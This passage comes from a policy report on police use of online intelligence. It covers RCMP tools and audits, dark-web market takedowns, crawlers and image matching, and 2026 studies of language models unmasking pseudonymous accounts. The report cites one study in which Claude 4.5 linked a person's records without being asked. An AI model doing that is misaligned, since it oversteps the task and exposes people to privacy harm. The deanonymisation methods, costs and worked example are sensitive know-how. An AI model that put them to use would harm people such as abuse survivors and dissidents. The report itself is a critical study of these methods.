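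| Stop using Babel X's login-protected sources until it had checked each one | Refused; it said it had reviewed the product enough |
| Apply the same checks to Navigator and similar tools | No commitment to review tools already in use |
| Publish detailed descriptions of sources and purposes | Agreed to update the descriptions, but probably only in general terms |

### Did the tools help?

In *Babel X platform*, a public summary of its privacy assessment, the RCMP says the software finds more relevant and accurate information than an ordinary search engine, collects less unrelated material and makes the force's work more efficient. These benefits are plausible, since searching by place, time and subject should leave officers fewer useless results to read. But the summary gives no figures for time saved, cases solved or threats found.

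The RCMP's *Audit of Open Source Information* (2021) covers the year to March 2019 and does not examine whether online information affected police decisions. It reports that few units adopted Social Studio after senior officers promoted it, because many thought it did not meet their needs.

The auditors found that 106 of the 110 employees in their sample, mostly intelligence analysts, had the required training, but only 15 had proper authorisation for their online searches. Only 7 had correctly completed the form for recording discreet identities, such as fake accounts. Some employees had broken the rules by joining closed Facebook groups to learn about coming protests. These weaknesses can also harm prosecutions. The auditors cite *R. v. Hamdan*, a 2017 case in British Columbia in which the RCMP's improper capture of online material contributed to a failed prosecution.

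In its *Transparency Blueprint* of September 2024, the RCMP disclosed that it had used spyware on 49 devices in 32 investigations between 2017 and 2022. But it gave no such count for open-source tools, promising details about them in a later publication. With a count, an evaluator could at least sample cases and examine what the software had added.

### What had changed by late 2026

The force has since strengthened its rules on paper. In the year to March 2025, it completed a privacy assessment of all its operational open-source collection. According to the summary, RCMP's *Collection and use of open source information from the Internet*, the definition of open-source information now explicitly includes the dark web and some commercially acquired data. A vetting programme set up after the Clearview case must assess new tools, and the policy now also covers intrusive tools already in use.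 These changes partly meet the third recommendation.

But the summary still describes the information as publicly available and puts it in a low-risk category for information that a person has provided "with consent". That classification is hard to reconcile with the Commissioner's concern that some suppliers had shown no sign of obtaining consent.

Other changes have been slow. The action plan that followed the 2021 audit was due to be completed that March, but RCMP's *Internal Audit, Evaluation and Review*, a progress table with entries as late as January 2026, lists it as 67% complete. In November 2025, the force adopted a policy of making information "open by default", subject to privacy and security. Yet RCMP's *National Technology Onboarding Program*, the vetting programme's web page, lists only two transparency publications, and neither is devoted to open-source tools.

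The RCMP has also continued to buy commercial software. CanadaBuys' *M7594-263023*, a government contract notice, records a one-year licence for a program from the American company Sayari, starting in November 2025. The RCMP awarded the contract without competition. The notice does not show what checks the force made on Sayari's data.

According to the House of Commons of Canada's official summary, *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026) would "clarify" police officers' ability to obtain and act on publicly available information. Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 on December 3, 2026, and returned it to the Commons with amendments. Much of the bill's effect depends on how courts interpret "publicly available". If they read it as broadly as the RCMP has, police could rely on the new wording when they use a vendor's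 copies of login-protected material. A narrower reading would cover little more than what an officer can already see on an open page.

The bill would also let courts order the release of subscriber information, such as the name and address behind an account, on reasonable suspicion of a crime. In November, Dufresne asked senators to narrow it because it could reach the customers of dating apps and health services. Bronskill (2026), in *Privacy commissioner calls for new curbs on government's 'lawful access' bill*, also reports the government's reply that the order would not reveal the contents of messages. If police want to identify an anonymous author, such an order has an advantage over buying data from a broker because a judge must approve it first.

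The rules for vendors may also change, because in June 2026 the government gave notice of a bill to update the private-sector privacy law. The Commissioner's argument about unlawful collection depends on that law. European law also limits the collection of public data.

The problem extends to Canada's military. In November 2026, the country's national security review agency found that the military had legal authority to collect public information online, but that its policy did not adequately address the privacy risks. Bronskill (2026) reports in *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* that the agency also found weaknesses in oversight.

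### A check before buying

The Commissioner asked for "a reasonable level of assurance" about suppliers. An agency could combine the report's criteria with the lessons of the RCMP's audit in a six-step check. It should apply the check to each database behind a product, including any the vendor adds later. The steps cover legality before accuracy so that the agency does not spend time testing data it cannot lawfully use.

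1. **Source.** Find out who gathered the data, from which sites, and whether a visitor could see it without an account. If the vendor will not say, leave that database out of the contract.
2. **Lawfulness.** Ask how the supplier collected the data and what law or consent allowed it to do so. For intrusive sources, require a signed statement with supporting evidence, and compare it with the supplier's advertising and licence terms. Decide separately whether officers need a judge's permission.
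3. **Accuracy.** Test the product on accounts whose owners the agency already knows, and count wrong matches and outdated records. Require officers to look for the original post before they act on a copy.
4. **Need.** Name the task, such as finding missing people, and run the same cases through an ordinary search engine. Buy access only if the paid source adds enough to justify the intrusion.
5. **Retention.** Set a deletion date and a secure place for storage. The RCMP's auditors found analysts keeping some material indefinitely and storing large files on USB drives. The danger is real: the force separately lost an unencrypted drive with data affecting more than 1,700 people, and a criminal copied and sold the contents, according to RCMP's *2024-2025 Annual Report to Parliament on the Administration of the Privacy Act* (2025).
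6. **Audit.** Log who searched, for what and why, and have someone outside the unit examine a sample. Record which searches produced a useful lead, so that the agency has figures when it decides whether to renew the contract.

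## Police operations against dark-web markets and child abuse sites

The RCMP published no figures on what its dark-web searches achieved. Police elsewhere have seized dark-web markets and made hundreds of arrests in large cases. These cases show that police can catch criminals who use Tor, but most did not depend on a crawler.

### How investigators got in

| Operation | Way in | Published figures |
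|---|---|---|
| AlphaBay, 2017 | The founder's mistake | About 200,000 users and 40,000 vendors |
| Hansa, 2017 | A tip, a seized server and undercover control | Two administrators arrested, data on more than 420,000 users |
| Kidflix, 2025 | Possibly a crawler, then payment tracing and a seized server | 1.8 million users, 1,393 suspects, 79 arrests |
| RapTor, 2025 | Seized servers and undercover purchases | 270 arrests |
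| Alice, 2026 | A crawler and payment tracing | 440 customers identified, about 600 people under investigation |
| TorNado, 2026 | Users of closed markets, payment tracing | 354 arrests |

AlphaBay was the largest criminal market on the dark web, and DEA's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down* (2017) linked it to fatal overdoses. It had 200,000 users and 40,000 vendors, according to the security company Tripwire, when Thai police arrested its founder, Alexandre Cazes, on July 5, 2017. The market fell because Cazes had been careless. The US government's court filings say that its welcome emails to new members included his personal Hotmail address. Anyone who had joined early and kept the email had this clue to his identity.

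The Hansa case seems to have begun with a tip. Bitcoin Magazine reported that the security company Bitdefender had allegedly helped Europol find the market's infrastructure. German police arrested two administrators, and on June 20, 2017, Dutch police secretly took over the site. They moved it from Lithuania to their own servers and kept it open for a month, while customers placed about 1,000 orders a day, according to DutchNews.nl (2017).

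The police timed the two operations to work together. They expected AlphaBay's users to move to Hansa once AlphaBay closed, according to *Dark Web Solutions*, a brochure from TNO, a Dutch research institute that works with the police. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* reports that new registrations at Hansa rose eightfold. Andy Greenberg described in Wired in 2018 how officers had rewritten Hansa's code to record passwords and copy messages before encryption. They also staged a fault that deleted the sellers' product photographs. When sellers uploaded the photographs again, the police saved the location data that some cameras had stored in the files.

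The leads for Operation RapTor came mostly from earlier seizures. The US Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seize Record Amounts of Illegal Drugs* credits infrastructure seized from the Nemesis, Tor2Door, Bohemia and Kingdom markets. In a related case, an undercover agent bought tablets advertised as oxycodone on Incognito Market. Tests showed that they contained fentanyl, which a crawler could not have detected from the advert.

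TorNado was larger. It ran from May 2025 to October 2026 and targeted people who had traded on those four markets or on a fifth, Archetyp, all already offline. Zorz (2026) reports in *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* that Europol's analysts traced payments, but does not describe how investigators first identified each suspect. The seized servers are a likely source. The number of arrests depends on national practice. Finland made one arrest but interrogated people 159 times, while the United States made 132 arrests.

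Archetyp alone had more than 600,000 users when police closed it in June 2025, according to Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025). Even if everyone arrested in TorNado had used Archetyp, they would have been fewer than one in 1,600 of its users. The seizures were still substantial, with American authorities alone taking 4.8 tonnes of drugs and 152 firearms.

### What crawling added to the Kidflix and Alice cases

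Kidflix was a dark-web streaming site for videos of child sexual abuse. Bavarian investigators, who led the case, worked on it from 2022 and closed the site in March 2025. The evidence that a crawler found the site is weak. Schneider (2025), in *How was Kidflix shut down?*, told university students that investigators had noticed it through a "Darknet Monitor", but cited no source. The claim is plausible because Bavarian prosecutors helped develop Dark Web Monitor, a search engine for hidden sites that the Bavarian government says has helped in several child abuse cases.

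Police found most of the suspects through their payments rather than their posts. The blockchain, a public ledger of every Bitcoin transaction, shows the addresses that sent and received the money but not their owners' names. Investigators identify an address that belongs to a criminal site and look for payments to it from an exchange, a company where people buy and sell cryptocurrency. The exchange often knows its customers' names. Fortune (2025) reported that the exchange Binance found 120 Kidflix users among its customers.

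The Hacker News (2025) reports that police identified all 1,393 suspects through payment analysis. That is about one suspect for every 1,300 registered users. Some people probably had several accounts, and many visitors would have left no payment to trace because the site offered lower-quality videos free. heise online's *Kidflix* reports that when police closed the site, they had not caught its administrators.

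The best result was the protection of 39 children, according to The Record's *CSAM platform Kidflix shut down by international operation*. In one case, in January 2024, more than a year before the closure, police in Chemnitz arrested a man who had searched for abuse images on the site and had "offered his young son for games" (Connor, 2025, *Germany shuts down major child sexual abuse image platform*). Child protection services took charge of the boy.

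Operation Alice offers better evidence for crawling. In March 2026, police shut down more than 373,000 dark-web addresses that they attribute to one man in China. Riehle (2026) reports in *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform* that more than 90,000 of them advertised child abuse material. Others offered stolen card details or access to hacked computers. All the offers were scams that gave paying customers nothing.

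According to heise online's *Operation Alice* (2026), investigators tracked down the operator with Dark Web Monitor and GraphSense, a program that traces cryptocurrency. They traced the money to a legitimate payment company, whose records linked customers to the packages they had tried to buy. CFLW, a Dutch company that analysed the sites with Dark Web Monitor, claims in *‘OP Alice’ dismantles enormous dark web child abuse network* (2026) that its work established the lead.

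CFLW has an interest in making that claim. Thomas Goger, deputy head of the Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors, gave a more limited account in *CSH Cryptocurrency Analysis Helps Shut Down Around 370,000 Dark Web Sites*, an article from the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute that developed GraphSense. He said investigators already suspected that the abuse pages were connected, but only the institute's methods revealed that many other fraudulent offers belonged to the same network. The joint work had begun in 2022 with a few dozen pages. Automated analysis therefore greatly enlarged the investigation, which is more than the other cases show.

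About 10,000 people had paid the scam sites, according to TechRadar's *Global Europol crackdown knocks over 373,000 dark web sites offline* (2026), so the police identified roughly 4% of them. One of those identified was a 31-year-old father who had tried to buy a 70-gigabyte package for $20. A court later convicted him. The alleged operator was still wanted when the police announced their results.

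### How dark-web crawlers work and where they fail

On the dark web, a crawler starts with a list of known site addresses, often taken from directories that Tor users consult. It follows links and collects details such as email addresses, encryption keys and cryptocurrency addresses. A classifier then sorts the pages by subject. If two shops ask for payment to the same Bitcoin address, they probably have the same owner, even when their names and designs differ. Software can find such connections across hundreds of thousands of pages, too many for a team of officers to read.

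Crawlers often miss sites for simple reasons. *Intelligence and Hunting on the Dark Web*, a technical guide from Navigating the Dark Web, demonstrates a tool that collects only clickable links and misses addresses written as plain text. Sites may also disappear or change address between visits.

Logins are a greater obstacle because many child abuse forums demand illegal images from anyone who wants to join. German law now lets investigators submit computer-generated images instead, but an officer who does this is working undercover, which goes beyond using a crawler to read open pages. An AI agent that could register accounts and chat with administrators would raise the same legal questions as a human officer, as well as those about AI personas.

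Copies also distort the results. In *Ein Jahr Dark Web Monitor* (2021), Bavaria's justice ministry announced that the search engine had found more than a million dark-web domains and had led to several criminal investigations, including one into fake vaccination certificates, but it gave no error rates. The number of domains is a poor measure of crime, since one person may control a third of a million of them. CFLW claims that the Alice network covered almost half of the dark web. If that is even roughly right, any estimate of the criminal share of Tor sites depends heavily on whether researchers count copies.

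Scams can mislead analysts even when a classifier labels pages correctly. It would be right to label an Alice shop as advertising child abuse material, but an analyst who counted such shops to estimate the supply would greatly overestimate it. Sellers may also use coded words, which language models often misread unless they are given example posts.

Keyword classifiers make cruder mistakes. In the guide's demonstration, a program labelled a link directory's privacy policy as both "Hacking" and "Shop". It also labelled a page for checking digital signatures as "Hacking".

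Published tests cover only part of this work. In 2023, South Korean researchers introduced DarkBERT, a language model trained on pages from Tor, which sorted dark-web pages by subject slightly better than general models of similar size. All of these models are far smaller than current ones. Tests on saved pages also measure only how well a model sorts what the crawler has already collected, not how many sites the crawler missed.

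More recent tests, such as *CyberThreat-Eval*, mostly cover hacking and rarely the dark web. Police could produce better evidence by listing the sites that undercover officers and informants found in one year, then checking how many the crawler had already flagged. This would estimate the crawler's recall, although it would miss sites that no one had found.

### Matching known abuse images

Software can recognise a known abuse image far more reliably than it can judge whether a threat is serious. After trained analysts confirm that an image is illegal, a program converts it into a string of numbers called a digital fingerprint and compares this with the fingerprints of images found elsewhere.

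The simplest image fingerprint, a cryptographic hash, changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. Perceptual fingerprints, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also find altered copies. PhotoDNA shrinks the picture, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. A resized copy produces nearly the same numbers, and the program reports a match if the difference is small enough.

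Image matching works well because the software only has to determine whether two pictures are the same, not interpret what someone meant. A person can check a match by looking at both images.

The low error rate matters most when illegal images are rare. Suppose a crawler examines 10 million images, 1,000 of which are on the list. If it finds 95% of them and wrongly matches one harmless image in a million, it will report 950 correct matches and about 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. A classifier with the same recall and a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 100,000 images. These rates are illustrative. A loose matching threshold or a mistake in the list would make the results worse.

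The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, runs Project Arachnid, a crawler that looks for known abuse images and asks companies to remove them. In 2021, the centre published a review covering more than 5.4 million images and more than 760 companies. Half of the images were gone within a day of the notice, but the same company had already received an earlier notice about nearly half of the images. About 97% of the material was on the ordinary web, and Tor sites mattered mainly because they directed people to it.

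Removal notices are much less useful on Tor, because the charity usually can't tell which company hosts a hidden site. Fingerprints of known files can still save investigators time after a seizure. Police found more than 91,000 videos in the Kidflix case, and by setting aside known files, they could concentrate on children nobody had yet identified. When the Bavarian authorities announced the site's closure in April 2025, they had identified two children in Germany from the videos, according to the Bavarian government's *Herrmann und Eisenreich* (2025).

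Fingerprints cannot detect new images, including new AI-generated ones. Companies need classifiers to detect those, which raises the problem of context again. In 2022, The New York Times reported that Google had flagged photographs a father had taken of his toddler for a doctor. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

### What happened to trade after market closures

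Closing a market usually moves much of its trade elsewhere. In *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (2020), ElBahrawy and colleagues analysed 133 million Bitcoin transactions to study 24 unexpected closures, some caused by police raids and some by fraud. Most users who kept trading after their market closed moved to a single existing market, usually the one with the most trade, and their spending soon recovered. The study didn't measure how much harm a closure prevented among people who stopped buying.

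An earlier study by Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that trade recovered within a month or two of Operation Onymous, a 2014 police action against several markets. According to Zorz, Europol's 2026 assessment of organised crime online likewise describes criminals quickly moving to new platforms as old ones close, and markets splitting into sites that specialise in one kind of crime.

Hansa may have been an exception, because its users learned that they had been trading on a police site. A Dutch officer told Krebs on Security (2017) that the aim was to stop users from feeling safe on any dark market. To examine the effect, Rolf van Wegberg of TNO studied 220 vendors who joined a rival, Dream Market, that summer. He compared their names, encryption keys and past activity to see where they had come from and whether they had changed their behaviour (*Project DarkTOOLS*).

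According to TNO findings reported by Wired in 2018, most vendors who fled AlphaBay soon appeared on other sites. Vendors from Hansa either did not reappear or had changed their identities so thoroughly that the researchers could not recognise them. Any who returned with new names and better security would be harder to catch than before. TNO advises the police and helped create Dark Web Monitor, so an independent study would be more convincing.

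Researchers have less evidence about trade moving to Telegram and other messaging apps. TorNado investigators pursued vendors on forums, single-seller shops and encrypted messaging services, so some trade was taking place through messaging. But researchers who follow Bitcoin payments between known markets can't easily see a deal arranged in a private chat. Some of the trade that seems to disappear after a market closes may have moved to these apps.

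Telegram markets can recover quickly too. In May 2025, Telegram banned the channels of Huione Guarantee, a huge Chinese-language market used by scammers and money launderers. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported that much of the business moved within weeks to a competitor on the same app.

Closing a market can help police even if trade soon recovers. The market's server may contain years of messages and payment records that help them find violent or prolific sellers, which is a good reason to seize it. A claim that the closure reduced drug use would require evidence on sales, prices or overdoses across all the places where people buy drugs.

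### Lawful users of Tor

Journalists, human rights activists and people living under oppressive governments use Tor to protect themselves. The National Institute of Justice's *Taking on the Dark Web* (2020), a US government account of an expert workshop, describes a significant portion of dark-web activity as lawful. A crawler that saves everything will copy a support group's forum as well as a drug shop, and the classifier may label both as criminal.

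Police reply that such a crawler reads only open pages. The Bavarian government describes Dark Web Monitor as a directory built from freely accessible sources. This answers part of the objection, because copying an open page does not identify someone who only reads it. The reply is weaker for people who write on such sites. They may have chosen Tor because a single recognisable detail could endanger them, and software that links accounts by writing style could identify them from an old post.

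Payment tracing is more selective than crawling, since investigators can start from a criminal site's address and leave lawful sites alone. A police force could make its crawlers more selective by deleting pages that fall outside a short list of serious crimes and keeping only a fingerprint of each deleted page to avoid collecting it again. Outsiders could check a sample of the pages it retained.

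### When police run a criminal site

For a month, Dutch police operated Hansa, a market that sold dangerous drugs and took 1,000 orders a day, or roughly 30,000 in total. The Next Web reported that the police worked with postal and courier companies to intercept parcels. They probably had less control over shipments between other countries. Hansa banned the sale of fentanyl during the takeover. The officer who spoke to Krebs on Security said that a member of the site's staff had started the discussion about the ban and that the police had contributed their opinion.

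The police case for keeping Hansa open is that, if they had closed it at once, most customers would probably have bought the same drugs on another market, and the police would have learned much less about the sellers. The research on closures supports this argument, but it does not cover people who joined Hansa because the police had left it open, or show that a month was necessary.

It is harder for police to justify running a child abuse site than a dark-web market, because each viewing of an image can harm the child again. In 2015, the FBI seized a site called Playpen and ran it for about two weeks, sending visitors software that revealed their internet addresses. Two years later, the agency reported at least 350 arrests in the United States and the identification or rescue of 55 American children. Some judges ruled that the warrant was invalid, but most courts still allowed the evidence.

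Australian police ran a child abuse forum called Childs Play for 11 months until September 2017. The Norwegian newspaper VG discovered the operation and reported that officers had posted an abuse image to maintain their cover. The police replied that they were trying to find children who were still being abused and the people responsible. That is a strong reason for such an operation, but the children in the shared images had no say in it. Using computer-generated images instead may reduce this harm if they are made without real victims' pictures.

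The Alice sites were less troubling in that police had not created them and customers never received the promised files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Alice Takes Down 370,000+ Dark Web Sites* describes them as a "useful honeypot" for police during an investigation of nearly five years. But the shops displayed images of severe abuse, so leaving them online still caused harm. Authorities acted during the investigation when they learned that children were in acute danger.

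Experts at the American workshop also worried that people who used markets created by police would claim entrapment. Taking over an existing market is easier to defend, since its customers have already shown they are willing to trade. It becomes harder to defend if officers add new products, lower prices or urge hesitant buyers to order. A judge should therefore approve the takeover in advance, set an end date and require officers to record every sale or image they allow.

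### Sending suspects' data abroad

Dutch police obtained data on more than 420,000 Hansa users, according to Hackread, and passed the delivery addresses of about 10,000 foreign buyers to Europol. Many of those buyers may have placed only small orders, as the National Institute of Justice cites research that most dark-web drug sales were for less than $100. The same police record of a small order may lead to a warning in one country and prison in another.

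An address is also weak evidence on its own, because a buyer can use a neighbour's name or an empty flat. Payment records can also mislead. In Operation Ore, which began in 2002, British police investigated more than 7,000 people after American investigators sent them card details from a company that sold access to child abuse sites. The journalist Duncan Campbell, who also gave expert evidence for defendants, reported that some were victims of card fraud. A false accusation of this kind can ruin a person's life before any trial. The Court of Appeal upheld a leading conviction in 2010, so Campbell's findings did not discredit the whole operation.

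Police say that evidence has to cross borders because criminals and victims are in many countries, and that local officers check it before acting. In the Kidflix case, for example, German police sent information to Britain in February 2025. The National Crime Agency (2025) identified 63 British users and passed their details to 28 local forces, which had arrested 30 people by April 2.

In Albania, the information led prosecutors to open their own case and police to arrest a 29-year-old man. The Council of Europe's *Albania, Germany and others* explains how this worked under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that provides for cooperation between countries, orders requiring companies to preserve data or identify a subscriber, and the seizure of stored data. These steps give authorities several chances to notice a mistake if they treat the foreign list as a lead and look for independent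 evidence.

A mistake is harder to correct once several agencies hold copies of the record. If British police clear someone on a German list, Europol and every other recipient need to know. Agencies could attach a case number to each shared record and be required to report whether the person was charged, cleared or never investigated. These reports would also show how often payment tracing had led police to the right person, which the Kidflix, Alice and TorNado announcements did not include. How long Europol may keep data on people with no proven link to crime is a separate legal question.

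## Experiments on linking anonymous accounts to real people

Tracing payments works only if a suspect has paid for something. If the suspect only writes, investigators have to start from the posts. Most forum users are pseudonymous, so readers can connect all the posts under one nickname but do not know who wrote them. Finding the person behind the nickname, called deanonymisation, could take a skilled investigator hours per account, but in 2026 several research teams showed that language models can often do it in minutes.

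### Clues that connect accounts

| Clue | How it can connect accounts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reused name | An unusual nickname appears on two sites | Strangers choose the same nickname |
| Writing style | Two accounts share spellings, punctuation and favourite phrases | Members of one forum or profession write alike |
| Posting times | Two accounts are active and silent at the same times | Millions of people keep the same hours |
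| Images | The same room or watermark appears in both accounts' photographs | People copy each other's pictures |
| Contacts | Both accounts talk to the same people | Friends and colleagues share contacts |
| Personal details | Both authors mention the same job, town and hobbies | Details may be jokes, lies or out of date |

A single clue is rarely enough to link an anonymous account to a real person. In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) studied what strangers can learn from public profiles. They note that Sherlock, a program that searches other sites for a nickname, produces many false positives.

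People find it hard to withhold personal details because each one seems harmless. Suppose the swimmer who threatened to burn down the town hall has posted as "lanefour" for three years. In separate discussions, he has mentioned that he teaches chemistry, owns a greyhound and ran the town's half marathon last spring in just under two hours. The town has 50,000 adults, but its schools' websites list only 20 chemistry teachers. Two of them appear in the published race results, and one finished in just under two hours. The local newspaper once photographed him with a greyhound, so the police now have a name for the account.

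The same reasoning can identify the wrong person. If the swimmer teaches in a neighbouring town, he is not among the 20 teachers, but one of them may have run the race in a similar time. The greyhound would then be the only detail that could rule that teacher out before the police visited.

### Matching accounts on a large scale

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models can link anonymous accounts to real people. To score the results, they needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they used accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from these accounts, then tested whether the software could match them to the right LinkedIn profiles. They also split Reddit users' histories in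 two and tested whether the software could match the halves.

In the first experiment, an AI agent received a summary of each Hacker News account and searched the web for its owner. It identified 226 of 338 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. On Reddit, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics and gave five wrong names. Among 36 people who had discussed their careers, it identified only 9 and gave one wrong name.

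For larger tests, the researchers replaced the web search with a fixed set of candidates. A language model summarised what each user's posts revealed. The software converted the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then used these to shortlist the most similar candidates. Another model selected the most likely match from the shortlist, or selected none. The software then gave each match a confidence score. Raising the minimum score increases precision but lowers recall, which here means the share of people with a true match whom the system correctly identifies.

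| Task | Searches | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Recall of older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| Match Reddit users' posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match Reddit users' earlier and later posts, at least a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | About 33% | Almost 0% |

Recall at 90% precision rose to about 55% in the LinkedIn test and 8.5% in the film test. The film test was harder because the software could use only people's opinions of films, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. Recall at 90% precision was 3% for those users and 48% for users who had mentioned at least ten films in both places.

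The older method comes from a 2008 study that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, giving more weight to rarely rated films. It was designed for structured tables, so it is at a disadvantage with forum posts. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared it with language models on the original Netflix data, with 1,000 candidates. Given eight ratings per person, the old method and GPT-5 both found the right user about 98–99% of the time. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the old method and 53% for Claude 4.5. The newer models' main advantage is therefore that they can use ordinary writing.

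Real pseudonymous accounts may be harder to identify than those in the tests. People who link to their LinkedIn profile are not hiding, and they may reveal more about themselves even with the link removed. The models may also have seen some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts in training. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for these reasons, but argue that a cautious system should not name the wrong person more often outside the tests.

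### Models that guess, remember and link without being asked

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested newer models on 822 invented interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity. The five best set-ups identified 47–48% of the people. Only 18–45% of all the names the six strongest set-ups suggested were correct, but 89–97% of the names given with high confidence were. An agency that ignored the confidence ratings would therefore collect mostly wrong names.

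Three of the models identified 15–28% of the people from what they had learned in training, without searching the web. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave another answer, 82% of those answers named a specific wrong person.

A model may also identify people when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables of invented records, with one table anonymous, and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In 70–80% of cases, Claude 4.5 linked the records of the one person who appeared in both tables, while GPT-5 did so in 0–25%. A police analyst who asks for a summary of a forum might therefore receive the identity of a member the police were not authorised to investigate.

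### Writing style and dark-web sellers

Writing style is more useful for checking a suspect than for finding one. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave a GPT-4.1 agent measurements of news articles, such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation. When the agent had 500 earlier articles by a suspected author, it recognised that author's work with an F1 score of 83%. Without a suspect, the right author was among its top three guesses only 16% of the time when it had a database of journalists' articles prepared in advance, and never when it didn't.

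Results also depend on what people write about. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes attempts to link anonymous chatbot conversations to the people who wrote them. The software linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in a set of programming sessions, but for only about 10% of users in a set of general chats. Both figures are at a false acceptance rate of 10%, which is far too high for accusing anyone.

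Sellers on dark-web markets often keep their trade name when they move to another market, which gives researchers known matches between accounts. Saxena used adverts from seven markets to train software called VendorLink. It can recognise a known seller's adverts on another market. It can also compare the adverts of sellers with different names, and it treats those with very similar adverts as "potential aliases" of one person. But the number of potential aliases depends on how much similarity the researchers require, and a seller who copies a successful rival's advert will look like the same person.

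Saxena later added photographs, using 55,115 images from escort adverts in seven American cities. Software can link adverts through a recurring room, prop or watermark, even when the people shown are different. Such a link could mean that one trafficker is behind many adverts, or only that several independent workers rented the same hotel room. In the thesis, Saxena warns that errors in such systems can lead to wrongful accusations.

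### Why 90% precision can be too low

At 90% precision, about 100 of every 1,000 named matches are the wrong person, compared with about 10 at 99%. Investigators can work with either list if they treat the names as leads. If they searched the homes of all 1,000 people named at 90% precision, about 100 of those people would have nothing to do with the accounts.

Precision can also be much lower in police work than in a test. In the main tests by Lermen and colleagues, every person the software looked for was among the candidates. Police seldom know whether the person they are looking for is among theirs. Suppose they try to match 1,000 anonymous accounts to a database of named people. When an account's owner is in the database, the software names the right person 50% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. When the owner is absent, it still names somebody 5% of the time.

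| Accounts whose owner is in the database | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 9% |

As in searches for rare threats, precision falls because there are fewer right answers to find.

A larger pool of candidates causes a similar problem because it contains more strangers who happen to fit. There may be one greyhound-owning chemistry teacher in the swimmer's town and dozens in the country. To maintain its precision, the software has to name fewer people. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers estimate that it would be about 45% with a million, though this is a rough extrapolation. If the police keep the same confidence threshold as the pool grows, precision will tend to fall instead.

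Lermen and colleagues also estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, the software could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. To achieve that precision, it would have to wrongly name someone in no more than about one in a million searches where no match existed. The test included 5,000 such searches, far too few to establish so low an error rate. Even with no wrong names in those searches, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,700, and precision would then be below 2%.

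### What to check before a search or an arrest

Verification is one of the least studied stages of AI-assisted open-source work, according to Palmieri and colleagues, who recommend that human analysts remain responsible for it. For a match between an account and a person, the checks could run in this order:

1. **Read the original posts.** Confirm each detail that the software used, and consider whether it was a joke or is out of date.
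2. **Count the other people who fit.** If the police cannot rule out the second and third candidates, they have a shortlist and not an identification.
3. **Try to prove the match wrong.** Look for posts made when the suspect could not have written them. Location alone could have cleared the Argentine activist whom an AI tool mistook for a woman in Spain.
4. **Find evidence from another source.** With the necessary legal authority, police can ask the platform for login records and check whether they lead to the suspect's home or phone. More posts about greyhounds do not count as another source.
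5. **Establish who wrote the post and whether it is a crime.** Login records may lead to a household in which several people share a computer.

The first three checks use material the police already have or can read openly, so officers can rule out many wrong matches before they intrude further. A judge asked for a search warrant should also know how the software found the name, how many candidates it compared and how often its matches are correct in similar cases.

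### Who becomes easier to find

A language model can search years of posts by many suspects at once for mistakes less obvious than the email address that exposed AlphaBay's founder. This may help police identify offenders they previously lacked the time to pursue.

The evidence for this is indirect, however. Lermen and colleagues deliberately avoided testing truly pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts, and none of these experiments measured success against criminals who were trying to stay hidden. The film test also suggests that people are easier to identify when they reveal more. A careful drug seller who posts little except prices may therefore be harder to identify than a woman in a support group for abuse survivors who describes her children, her job and the town she left.

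Pseudonymity therefore protects journalists' sources, dissidents and victims less than it did. Unmasking someone used to take so much work that few people were worth the effort. At $1–$4 per attempt, a violent former partner could easily afford to try to identify one person, and a government could try to identify all 1,000 members of an opposition forum for at most $4,000. AI companies can refuse such requests, but two of the five best set-ups in the tests by Wen and Li used models that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

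Building a profile of someone whose name is already known is even cheaper. Casoria and Romano used language models to profile 14 volunteers, all cybersecurity professionals, from Facebook and LinkedIn pages visible to a logged-in user, at a cost of $0.14–$0.18 per person. Ninety-eight percent of the facts the software extracted were correct. The volunteers rated its inferences, such as those about their interests and tone, 4.7 out of 5 on average, although people tend to accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves. The software did not unmask anyone, but the results show how much more an investigator or a stalker could learn after doing so.

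### Which defences worked

Wen and Li tested six defences on 143 interviews, all of which at least one model had already identified. These are the results for five of them, across 12 model set-ups:

| Defence | Average share identified | Share identified by the most successful set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 97% |
| Remove names of people, places and organisations | 62% | 85% |
| Remove names and paraphrase the text | 46% | 66% |
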